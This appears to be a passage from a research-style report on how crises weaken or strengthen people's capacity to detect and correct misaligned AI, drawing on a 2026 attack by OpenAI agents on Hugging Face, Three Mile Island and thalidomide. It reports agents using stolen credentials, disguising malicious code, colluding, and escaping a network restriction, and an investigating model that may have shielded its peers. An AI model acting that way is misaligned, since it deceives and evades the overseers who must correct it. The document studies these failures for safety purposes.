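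The lack of legal powers also affects independence. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing for the analysis. Its investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. A group that depends on invitations has reason to be tactful, and more so during a crisis, when a company could easily claim to be too busy for outside investigators.

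### How many people could do this

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who can examine a frontier model for misalignment. The writer Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. The field has grown since, so suppose the total is now 1,000. Many develop training methods, study theory or try to understand the inner workings of small models. If one in five mostly tests or audits frontier models for misalignment, that makes 200. If half of those work for the developers, 100 are left for governments, independent groups and everyone else. These fractions are guesses, and a different definition of the work could easily halve or double the result.

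Most of these people live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and METR and Redwood are across the bay in Berkeley, which lies on an earthquake fault. Google DeepMind, UK AISI and Apollo are in London. The independent groups also share donors and recruit from one another and from the companies, so a shock to one of them would probably affect several.

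If 50 people left the outside group of 100, because a donor failed or governments moved them to urgent work on cyberattacks, the whole field would shrink by only 5%. That might not seem alarming, but half the independent capacity would be gone. The three investigators spent a combined 18 working days at OpenAI. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If each organisation's case needed the same effort, the total would be at least 1,800 working days, or 18 days each for 100 people and 36 days each for 50.

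Many of the incidents probably had the same cause and would not need separate investigations. But the 18-day figure excludes the preparation and writing that filled most of the four weeks before publication. It also excludes the time of OpenAI's own researchers, whose help the outsiders needed to understand how the company had put the data together. A shock that emptied the developer's safety team would therefore slow outside investigators too, even if they all kept their jobs.

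Losing 50 people would matter less if others could replace them quickly. Security firms employ many people who can trace an intrusion, but these specialists may have no experience judging whether an agent meant to deceive anyone. MATS keeps training new safety researchers, though a new graduate has not yet learned which odd results are worth pursuing.

### What the weapons laboratories forgot

The United States has already found that it could no longer make something its own experts used to make, a classified material code-named Fogbank that is used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989, and the government later dismantled the production facility. In 2000, the government decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed more Fogbank.

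GAO reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency built a new facility and struggled for years to make usable material. It spent about $69 million fixing the production problems, and the refurbishment fell about a year behind schedule.

Los Alamos eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning process was removing. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered. Better records of their methods would have helped, but records of what they believed they were doing would have left out the impurity's importance.

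The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI researchers publish much of their work, need no special factory and replace their methods so quickly that knowledge from 1989 would be useless anyway. A ten-year gap seems much less likely in AI because experts could return to work as soon as somebody paid them. The danger is a gap of one or two years in which models change and nobody follows the changes closely. The investigators at OpenAI misunderstood one of the agents' most common terms until their third visit, even though they had the transcripts and could ask the company's staff.

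Fogbank also suggests the value of keeping the original system as well as notes about it. OpenAI encrypted the model behind most of the attack and moved it to restricted storage, which protects the public and could still let investigators question the model later if the company allowed it. A bankrupt developer might delete its models and logs to save on storage costs, and if nobody had found the cause of an incident by then, it could become impossible to find.

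### When the investigator is also a suspect

AI systems can already do some of this work much faster than people. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. OpenAI is using its models to review about 50 petabytes of old records for signs of misalignment, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

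The METR and Redwood investigators gave most of the transcript reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and tried to check the results. They had no real alternative, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). If the average were two million, the full set would contain about two billion words, and one person reading 40 hours a week would need roughly 65 years to read it.

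The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large part of the data when it made a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. METR judged that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most such mistakes. The investigators did better when they could check an answer against solid evidence. For instance, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them to estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered. Checking an agent's judgement of why another agent had done something was much harder.

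GPT-5.6 Sol was also a suspect, since it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to side with whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to look again, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the plan.

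The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out, and they feared that reading about so much collusion might encourage Sol to collude too. That uncertainty affects some of their main findings. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This may be right, but it is the point on which a biased assistant would be most likely to mislead the investigators.

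An AI assistant that shares training with the model under investigation may share its faults, including ones nobody has identified. Human spot checks will probably catch the assistant's errors if the failure is mild. But if the model is good at hiding its aims, a closely related assistant might be equally good at it, and the people checking would have no reliable account to compare with the assistant's reports. AI help therefore becomes less trustworthy as the suspected misalignment becomes more serious.

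Investigators could use a model from another developer, but their options are limited. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from a hacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI's investigators had the same problem with Sol until OpenAI turned off the filters for them. A developer may also be unwilling to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor's model.

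Testing bodies could prepare for an emergency by choosing two or three unrelated models, arranging unfiltered access and keeping at least one on their own machines. They could also plant known examples of deception among the transcripts and count how many each model reports. A model might still report planted deception more honestly than real deception, so people would have to read some of the real transcripts. Three investigators with 1,300 transcripts could read only a few from beginning to end.

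## Three Mile Island and other crises that strengthened control

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is probably the best evidence that a shock can leave people better able to control a dangerous technology. The accident is a large part of why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has resident inspectors who need no invitation to enter American nuclear plants, whereas the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026 were invited.

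On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. The plant released some radiation, but nobody died.

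The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wanted to warn its other customers, but the company still hadn't done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

### Two inspectorates

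President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* argued that obeying government rules does not guarantee safety, so the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The commission also warned that many earlier safety recommendations had made little difference, and that new ones would fail too if the same organisations carried them out with the same attitudes.

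The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. By the end of 1980 every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined, and by 1985 INPO had more than 400 staff. INPO inspects plants, accredits training programmes and tells every member about incidents at the others, which would have included the stuck valve in Ohio.

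The NRC also inspected more, required better control rooms and made plants report abnormal events in more detail. Utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988. Their training staff grew eightfold in a decade, while the number of plants grew by two-thirds.

### What improved, and how much

The most careful study of the results is *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). It followed 47 reactors that were already running before 1976 through 5,349 periods of operation to estimate how likely a running reactor was to shut down unexpectedly. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a *scram*, in which control rods drop into the core within seconds. A scram strains the equipment and gives the safety systems another chance to fail, so fewer scrams should make a serious accident less likely.

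A reactor is more likely to stop again soon after a long repair, so the study adjusted for the length of the previous stoppage and the time since refuelling. The average risk of a stoppage was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91. The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. Twelve of the 15 riskiest improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest risk.

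Every American plant went through the reforms, so there is no unreformed group to compare them with. Plants also tend to run better as their staff gain experience, but that learning usually slows after the first decade, and these plants improved faster in their second, when the new training and equipment were in place. If the worst plants had simply been unlucky in the 1970s and returned to normal, the best plants should have got worse, but they mostly stayed the same. The reforms probably caused much of the improvement, though David and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results how much.

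Their measure also misses some important factors. By that measure, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest risk of all 47 before the accident, although it had the same valve flaw as its neighbour. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* shows a larger decline, with automatic scrams falling from over 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007. But that series starts six years after the accident, so it can't show how much the plants had improved since before it.

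### Why the nuclear reforms lasted

INPO had no legal powers. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe how some members challenged it during its first five years, until senior executives reviewed it and gave it more authority. Its inspection reports are confidential, but its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed meeting at which INPO ranks the plants in front of all the companies' chief executives.

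Nuclear executives cared about each other's plants because another meltdown anywhere might have shut them all. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), worked together. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the two top executives left.

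The 27 plants that improved significantly in the study by David and colleagues also saved a combined total of about $48 million a year on replacement electricity. But refuelling shutdowns lengthened from eight weeks to over 14, partly because of the new rules. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treated the accident as a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of regulation.

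The stronger controls that followed Three Mile Island may not have been permanent. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that a Republican Congress attacked the post-1979 safety culture in the 1990s. In 1998 a senator who controlled the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) threatened to cut it by about a third unless the agency eased its demands. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to save the owner money. The NRC still had its inspectors and training, but it had become less willing to use its power.

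### Thalidomide and the bill that was already waiting

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Newspapers told her story in July 1962, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a law that made companies prove a drug worked before selling it. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within a set time.

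Congress could act in three months because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill ready. His main concerns were high prices and useless drugs. The final law dropped his measures on prices and patents but kept the requirement to prove effectiveness, even though thalidomide was an effective sedative and the problem was its safety. The disaster affected when Congress acted, but much of the law's content came from the existing bill.

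The law has lasted for more than 60 years. Reviewers who re-examined the drugs approved since 1938 found about 1,000 products ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half.

Thomas Birkland calls events like these *focusing events*. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. He found that their effect depends on whether an organised group is ready to use them. American earthquakes led to more policy discussion than hurricanes did, because engineers and seismologists had been pressing for better earthquake preparation and no comparable group was lobbying over hurricanes.

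### The ratchet, and when it slips

Other theories suggest that crises strengthen governments even without such a group. The libertarian economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows in wars and depressions and shrinks afterwards, but never back to its earlier size, a pattern he called a ratchet. The historian Charles Tilly argued that European states grew strong because rulers who wanted armies had to build tax offices, courts and records to pay for them.

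Tilly's evidence comes mostly from the states that survived. By his count, Europe had some 500 independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, and war eliminated many of the rest. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that wars in Latin America mostly left governments with debts, because the governments borrowed instead of taxing.

Higgs's ratchet doesn't necessarily help the safeguards that a crisis has weakened, either. After 2001 the FBI moved fraud investigators to counterterrorism. That work grew and the ratchet kept it large, so the investigators never fully returned to fraud cases.

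Control weakened after COVID-19. Health officials had used old emergency powers to close businesses and require masks, and state legislators began removing those powers. KFF Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health authority by September 2021. The Washington Post counted at least 30 by March 2023, nearly all with Republican legislatures. Ohio's legislature gave itself the power to cancel health orders, and Kentucky limited many of its governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless legislators agreed to extend them.

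These counts give narrow limits and sweeping bans equal weight. Some of the laws were also reasonable, since one official probably shouldn't be able to close a state's businesses indefinitely. But many states will enter the next epidemic with less authority than they had in 2019.

Nuclear rules cost a few companies money and bothered almost no one else, while pandemic orders restricted nearly everyone, and many people came to hate them. Emergency powers over AI would probably be easier to keep if they restricted developers than if they cut off services that millions of people use.

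### What an AI disaster would have to do

Researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI have analysed what would make a disaster work as a warning shot. The event must be likely and happen early enough for people to respond. It must also be visceral, sudden and surprising, since people get used to slow change. The public must blame AI and turn against further development instead of demanding more AI for protection. The table shows roughly how they judge two candidates.

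| Requirement | Pandemic made with AI's help | AI cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible with present systems | Yes, since attacks without AI have already happened |
| Early enough | Doubtful, as it could overwhelm governments while AI development continues | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it stops services people use |
| Sudden and surprising | Yes | Doubtful, as people may get used to attacks |
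| Blamed on AI | Hard to establish | Likely |
| Turns people against AI development | Unlikely | Uncertain, as money may go to AI defences |

Pandemics make poor warning shots about AI because scientists often can't establish where a disease began, let alone whether a chatbot helped cause it. A developer's logs might show that it did, but only if the developer kept them and chose to share them. A pandemic could also weaken the institutions that were supposed to respond to the warning.

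Cyberattacks often make little impression on the public. An exception came in 2021, when criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline company's billing systems and the company stopped pumping fuel to the south-eastern United States. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. A more sophisticated attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it.

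An eighth requirement is that a workable policy already exists, with people in a position to promote it. The grading omits this requirement because it doesn't depend on the event, but the thalidomide case suggests it may matter more than the other seven.

Their standard for success is also demanding, because money spent on withstanding AI disasters counts as a failure unless development also slows. Three Mile Island made reactors safer, but it would do poorly by this standard because utilities kept finishing new ones throughout the 1980s.

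*Will there be warning shots?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, makes a more basic objection. It argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies could argue that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. This is a good argument against expecting a smaller version of the final disaster to come first. It applies less to events like Three Mile Island, where a partial failure exposed bad training and poor reporting that would also have mattered in a larger accident.

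Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an unprepared public will misread an AI disaster. One of them imagines an AI system that lets thousands of intensive care patients die. Hospitals at first blame power cuts or a faulty software update, lawyers offer other explanations, and most people have moved on by the time investigators find the cause. On this view, only people who already understand what such a disaster would mean will take it as a warning, so campaigners must persuade the public beforehand.

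One reader of that argument accepted that the groundwork was necessary but thought the prospect of a sudden opening called for different tactics, such as keeping draft policies ready and avoiding claims that would damage credibility beforehand. Another thought accidents were useful mainly to engineers, who need real failures to study, as aviation investigators do. A third expected people to overreact, as he thinks they do when self-driving cars kill someone. The second reply fits Davis-Besse well, because engineers there had everything they needed to learn the lesson in 1977. But it reached other plants only after an accident had frightened politicians and utilities into building a system to spread it.

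### The breaches of 2026 as a warning shot

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a small real-world test of these ideas. No criminal was directing the agents, so the blame clearly fell on AI. But the attack didn't cut off anyone's electricity or fuel, and most people had never heard of Hugging Face.

The companies reacted first. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations, halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's August pause did not fix the problem. On 20 September another of its agents got round a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause, covering all other training and use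 of its most capable models with tools.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Permanent evaluators would have much better access than the three investigators who visited OpenAI for six days. But companies can withdraw these promises. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

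The White House accord followed on 29 September, with six companies agreeing to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These are the main measures and their fate:

| Measure | Whom it binds | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, signed September 2025 | Frontier developers, by law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Large developers, by law | Takes effect January 2027 |
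| Export controls of June 2026 | Anthropic, by federal order | Lifted after nearly three weeks |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI, by its own choice | Lasted two weeks |
| Promises to admit outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own word | Depend on the companies |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No published way to check compliance |

California and New York passed the two laws with lasting force before the breaches, after years of argument and without a disaster. Both laws require companies to report serious safety incidents. This counts against Christiano's suspicion that societies may not act on AI until something goes wrong, although neither law gives inspectors powers close to the NRC's.

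INPO was voluntary too, so the accord could work without legal force. But a utility that ignored INPO faced higher insurance costs, embarrassment among its peers and a regulator that could close its plant. An AI company that ignores the accord faces little beyond bad publicity. Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by charging more to companies that refuse audits, and Congress could supply the rest.

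The November bill on compulsory reviews is also pending in Congress, but it covers hacking and weapons, not misalignment. If an AI system did serious harm next year by pursuing aims nobody gave it, legislators in a hurry would probably turn to that bill, much as they turned to Kefauver's, and pass a law that addresses a different danger.

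## What the cases have in common, and how much a shock lowers the odds of recovery

The eleven cases range from a few hours of maintenance in one control room to the collapse of a superpower. For each, the table shows which step of correction weakened most (or its nearest equivalent outside AI), by how much, and whether people then missed a problem they would normally have caught.

| Shock | Step affected | Loss | Duration | Who repaired it | Later problem missed? |
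|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance at Zurich, 2002 | Noticing | Conflict alert, phone lines, one of two controllers | About 20 minutes | Technicians, too late | Yes, two aircraft on a collision course |
| Soviet collapse, 1991 | Noticing | State science funding down 75% | Most of a decade | Russia and the United States | Yes, thefts of bomb material |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Noticing and acting | Financial crime cases down 40% | More than ten years | Nobody, fully | Yes, rising fraud |
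| Dengvaxia scare, 2017 | Convincing | Strong belief that vaccines are safe down from 82% to 21% | Partial recovery after two years | Nobody in particular | Probably worsened measles outbreaks |
| COVID-19, inspections | Noticing | FDA drug factory inspections down 78% | More than three years | The FDA, in part | Unknown |
| COVID-19, hospital AI | Noticing | More than 100 hospitals using a barely tested tool | About a year | University researchers | Yes, bad antibody tests on sale |
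| FTX bankruptcy, 2022 | Noticing and finding the cause | Perhaps 30% of three large donors' grants | About two years | Other donors and the AI boom | None known |
| Pentagon's wartime footing, 2025–26 | Noticing | Civilian posts in the testing office cut from 126 to 30, then 45 | Continuing | Nobody yet | None confirmed |
| Alarm over hacking, 2026 | Convincing | CAISI's public reports stopped | Since June 2026 | Nobody yet | None known |
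| No earlier shock (Hugging Face breach, 2026) | Finding the cause | None | None | None needed | Yes, several warnings |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Noticing (strengthened) | None; unplanned stoppages became 49% less likely | Gains lasted into the 1990s | Industry and the NRC | A corroded reactor lid, found late in 2002 |

"None known" may only mean that nobody looked. The FDA can't count the faults in factories its investigators never visited.

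Experienced people took the longest to replace, as the FDA found with its investigators. When anyone repaired the damage, it was often someone the shock had spared, such as the US government in the 1990s or the donors who remained after FTX collapsed.

### Control of the last danger and of other dangers

Several cases suggest that a shock strengthens control of whatever caused it and weakens control of other dangers. The best example is the attacks of 2001, after which counterterrorism grew while fraud investigation shrank. The Philippine government suspended the dengue vaccine within weeks, and parents lost confidence in other vaccines that had nothing wrong with them. The alarm over Mythos gave security agencies a larger role in testing models for hacking, while the centre that could have reported on misalignment stopped publishing.

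Similarly, rebuilding after a disaster can protect people against one hazard but leave them more exposed to another. A study of places hit by one disaster after another, summarised on the United Nations disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, calls these effects "asynergies". Raising a house on pillars, for instance, keeps out floods but can make the house more likely to fall in an earthquake. The study also found that repeated disasters can lead to learning and reform.

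The pattern has exceptions. After COVID-19, more than half of American states weakened the powers that officials had used against the virus. Environmental inspectors who had been through a hurricane inspected factories outside the disaster zone more closely, and Britain's misalignment research grew after its institute turned towards security. Three Mile Island fits only the first half of the pattern, because nobody seems to have measured whether reactor safety drew effort away from anything else. The maintenance at Zurich, the Soviet collapse and the FTX bankruptcy can't test the pattern, because they removed staff, equipment or money without creating a new threat to organise against.

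The pattern also doesn't cover the tools people use to fight an emergency. Hospitals adopted Epic's index before anyone had published a test of it, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without review, and the Pentagon told officials to field new AI models within 30 days. People relaxed their checks on these tools because they needed to use them. In a future war or pandemic, AI will probably be one of the tools, so scrutiny of it could fall even if nobody is distracted. But Three Mile Island suggests that scrutiny would more likely rise if an AI system caused the shock by pursuing aims nobody gave it.

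### A rough calculation

Suppose that in ordinary times each of the five steps of correction works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five work is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If a shock cuts each step to 80%, the chance falls to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Each step has become only slightly less reliable, but the chance of correction has fallen by almost half, because correction fails if any step fails.

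All the inputs in this calculation are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often people would succeed at any of the five steps with a misaligned AI. The arithmetic can only show which assumptions matter most.

How much shocks lower the odds of correction depends heavily on when the alignment failure happens. Suppose that each year brings a 10% chance of a shock, and that the damage lasts for that year. This is roughly in line with recent history, since the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and COVID-19 make three large shocks in about 25 years. If the alignment failure comes at a random time, institutions will be undamaged nine times out of ten. The chance of correction is 0.59 with undamaged institutions and 0.33 with damaged ones, so the average is 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.56. Shocks then lower the chance of correction by less than three percentage points.

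Toby Ord raised the same difficulty when asked about risk factors in episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Some people worry about "double catastrophes", in which a second disaster hits a world weakened by the first. Ord pointed out that if each has a one in 100 chance, both will happen only one time in 10,000, so it is hard for such combinations to add much risk unless something connects the two events.

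Lasting damage is one such connection. If each shock weakens institutions for three years instead of one, there is a 27% chance that institutions will be weakened when an alignment failure occurs at a random time. Christiano argues for another connection, that AI systems are more likely to fail, and to turn against their operators, during a shock. The table shows how each connection changes the result.

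| Assumption | Chance that correction succeeds |
|---|---|
| No shocks | 0.59 |
| Damage lasts one year, failure comes at a random time | 0.56 |
| Damage lasts three years, failure comes at a random time | 0.52 |
| Damage lasts five years, failure comes at a random time | 0.48 |
| Damage lasts one year, failure is five times as likely in a shock year | 0.50 |
| Damage lasts one year, failure is ten times as likely in a shock year | 0.45 |
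| Failure always comes during a shock | 0.33 |

The chance of at least one shock in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If Christiano is right about the timing, the conditions he fears would probably arise within a decade, so 0.33 would be a better guide than 0.56.

The starting figure of 90% may be too high. OpenAI had money, staff and several weeks of warnings in the summer of 2026, and still failed to stop its agents before they attacked another company. If each step works only 70% of the time, all five work 17% of the time, and a shock that cuts each step to 60% lowers this to 8%. That is a drop of nine percentage points, compared with 26 in the first example. The worse people are at correction in ordinary years, the less a shock can lower the odds of recovery, and the more they would gain from first improving correction in ordinary years.

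However, people may have time to go through all five steps twice. If the second attempt doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first, they succeed 83% of the time in ordinary years and 55% during a shock. Slow failures are more likely to leave time for a second attempt, which is another reason they are less dangerous than sudden ones.

### When safeguards fail together

The calculation so far treats the five steps as separate, but one shock can make several fail together, as the maintenance at Zurich did. The effect of such a common-cause failure on correction depends on whether the safeguards must all work in sequence or can back each other up.

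Correction needs every step in the chain to work, so overlapping failures do less harm than separate ones. If a power cut stops both the people who would notice a problem and the people who would investigate it, correction fails, but it would also have failed with only one group missing. Suppose each of the five steps works 80% of the time during a shock. Correction would succeed 80% of the time if the steps always succeeded or failed together, compared with about 33% if they failed independently.

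Backups, by contrast, protect less when their failures are correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

Each step of correction may well be reliable only because it has a backup. Suppose a developer's own monitoring and an outside testing body each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If they miss for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 9% of the time. In the next table, every step has a pair of safeguards like this, and only how often the two fail together changes.

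| How the two safeguards fail | Each step works | All five steps work |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| One failure in three comes from a shared cause | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Always together | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Every safeguard is as reliable in the last row as in the first, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would see no difference. For comparison, if a shock raised each safeguard's failure rate from 30% to 40% but the failures stayed independent, all five steps would work 42% of the time. A moderate amount of sharing lowers the odds nearly as much.

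Different parts of AI oversight could already fail from shared causes. The independent testing groups draw on the same donors, and the investigators of OpenAI's agents relied on an assistant that had taken part in the attack. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions in which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques would fail in the same conditions. One such condition is that developers are unwilling to accept the *safety tax*, the cost or lost performance that comes with making a system safe. A financial crisis or a war could make most developers unwilling to accept it at the same time, which would weaken techniques that have nothing else in common.

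### How long the gap lasts, and how fast AI moves

AI also keeps changing while the capacity to correct it is missing. METR measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, in hours of a skilled person's work. If a team of experts breaks up and takes two years to rebuild while time horizons double every four months, the team misses six doublings. A time horizon of 16 hours when the team broke up would have grown to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, when it returned. Many of the team's old testing methods may no longer work.

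A slower trend narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from a doubling time of seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025. At that pace, tasks would be about 11 times as long after two years, instead of 64.

The shock may itself slow AI progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power used for research and training, so halving the second halves the first. A four-month doubling time would become eight months, and the absent team would miss three doublings instead of six. The model assumes that computing power limits new ideas, so it would stop applying if AI systems could speed up research without more computers. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two families of AI models and found it roughly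 right, but they don't consider that decisive.

A war over Taiwan could have a larger effect. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a shooting war would probably destroy much of the island's chip manufacturing, and everyone would lose access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a new chip plant typically takes three to five years to build. If safety teams could rebuild in two years, they might be back at work well before the chip supply recovered.

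But existing chips would keep working. The same report cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's AI data-centre chips at any one time. A government that pooled several companies' chips for the war could therefore train larger models than before without new chips, at least for a while, and it would probably be in a hurry.

A market crash that slowed AI could still weaken our control over it in other ways. War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025) predicts that powerful interests would respond by pushing harder for looser technology export controls. People who had warned about advanced AI might also seem to have believed the industry's hype, which would make their next warning less likely to be heard.

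### When a shock helps

As a first approximation, a shock helps if it slows AI development by a larger proportion than it reduces our capacity to correct AI. Suppose a crash halves the pace of AI development and cuts that capacity by 30%. Safety researchers can then do 1.4 times as much work per unit of AI progress as before (0.7 ÷ 0.5).

However, AI development and safety work may not recover at the same speed. If development runs at half speed for one year and then returns to normal, while safety teams stay 30% smaller for three years, AI makes 2.5 years' worth of normal progress over the three years and safety researchers do 2.1 years' worth of normal work. That is 16% less safety work for each unit of progress than without the crash, so a shock that looked helpful at first would have done harm by the end. Something like this could follow a short crash, since investors can return within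 months but experienced testers take years to train.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a more exact condition for a deliberate pause in AI development. A month's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*. Here *m* is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month, measured by how much it reduces later danger, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of running the existing models for another month, since they stay in use during the pause.

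Gan's example covers an imagined 18-month period, from the first AI system that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The risk figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI development continues at full speed. At the start of the period, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. By about month 16, the existing models are so dangerous, and so little of the danger is still ahead, that pausing for another month raises the risk.

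These figures don't fit the two-stage claim well. Dividing *w* by *A* shows that, at the start of the period, a pause would still help even if safety research slowed to about 2% of its normal rate. A crash that stopped frontier development early could therefore help even if safety teams lost nearly all their staff. But Gan's pause stops development completely, and when it ends, safety research picks up where it would have been. A real shock might not have either effect. If safety research stops altogether, then under Gan's condition a pause only lengthens people's exposure to the existing models.

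The pace of safety research during the pause also depends on how companies use their computers. Gan finds that safety research runs at half its usual rate if companies turn all their computers over to paying customers, as a company short of money might well do. Moving the computers from building stronger models to safety research more than doubles the rate.

### Published estimates

The best-known published figures concern war. *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare's profile for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. Over the past 500 years, such wars have broken out about twice a century, or 2% a year. Clare's estimate is a little lower than that rate implies, partly because nuclear weapons and trade may have made war less likely. At the historical rate, there would be only a 20% chance of a peace as long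 as the one since 1945, so that peace is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

Clare puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. That estimate leaves out cases where people survive a war but later fail to correct an AI system. Clare discusses how a war could reshape institutions and how tension between countries could lead them to neglect safety, but gives no separate figure for either.

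Ord's estimate is broader. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if the world could be sure of avoiding war between great powers for a century, total existential risk would fall by about a tenth. He put that total at one in six, so the reduction would be between one and two percentage points. His figure includes AI, weapons and everything else that war makes worse, and it doesn't separate wars that speed up dangerous AI from wars that prevent people from correcting it.

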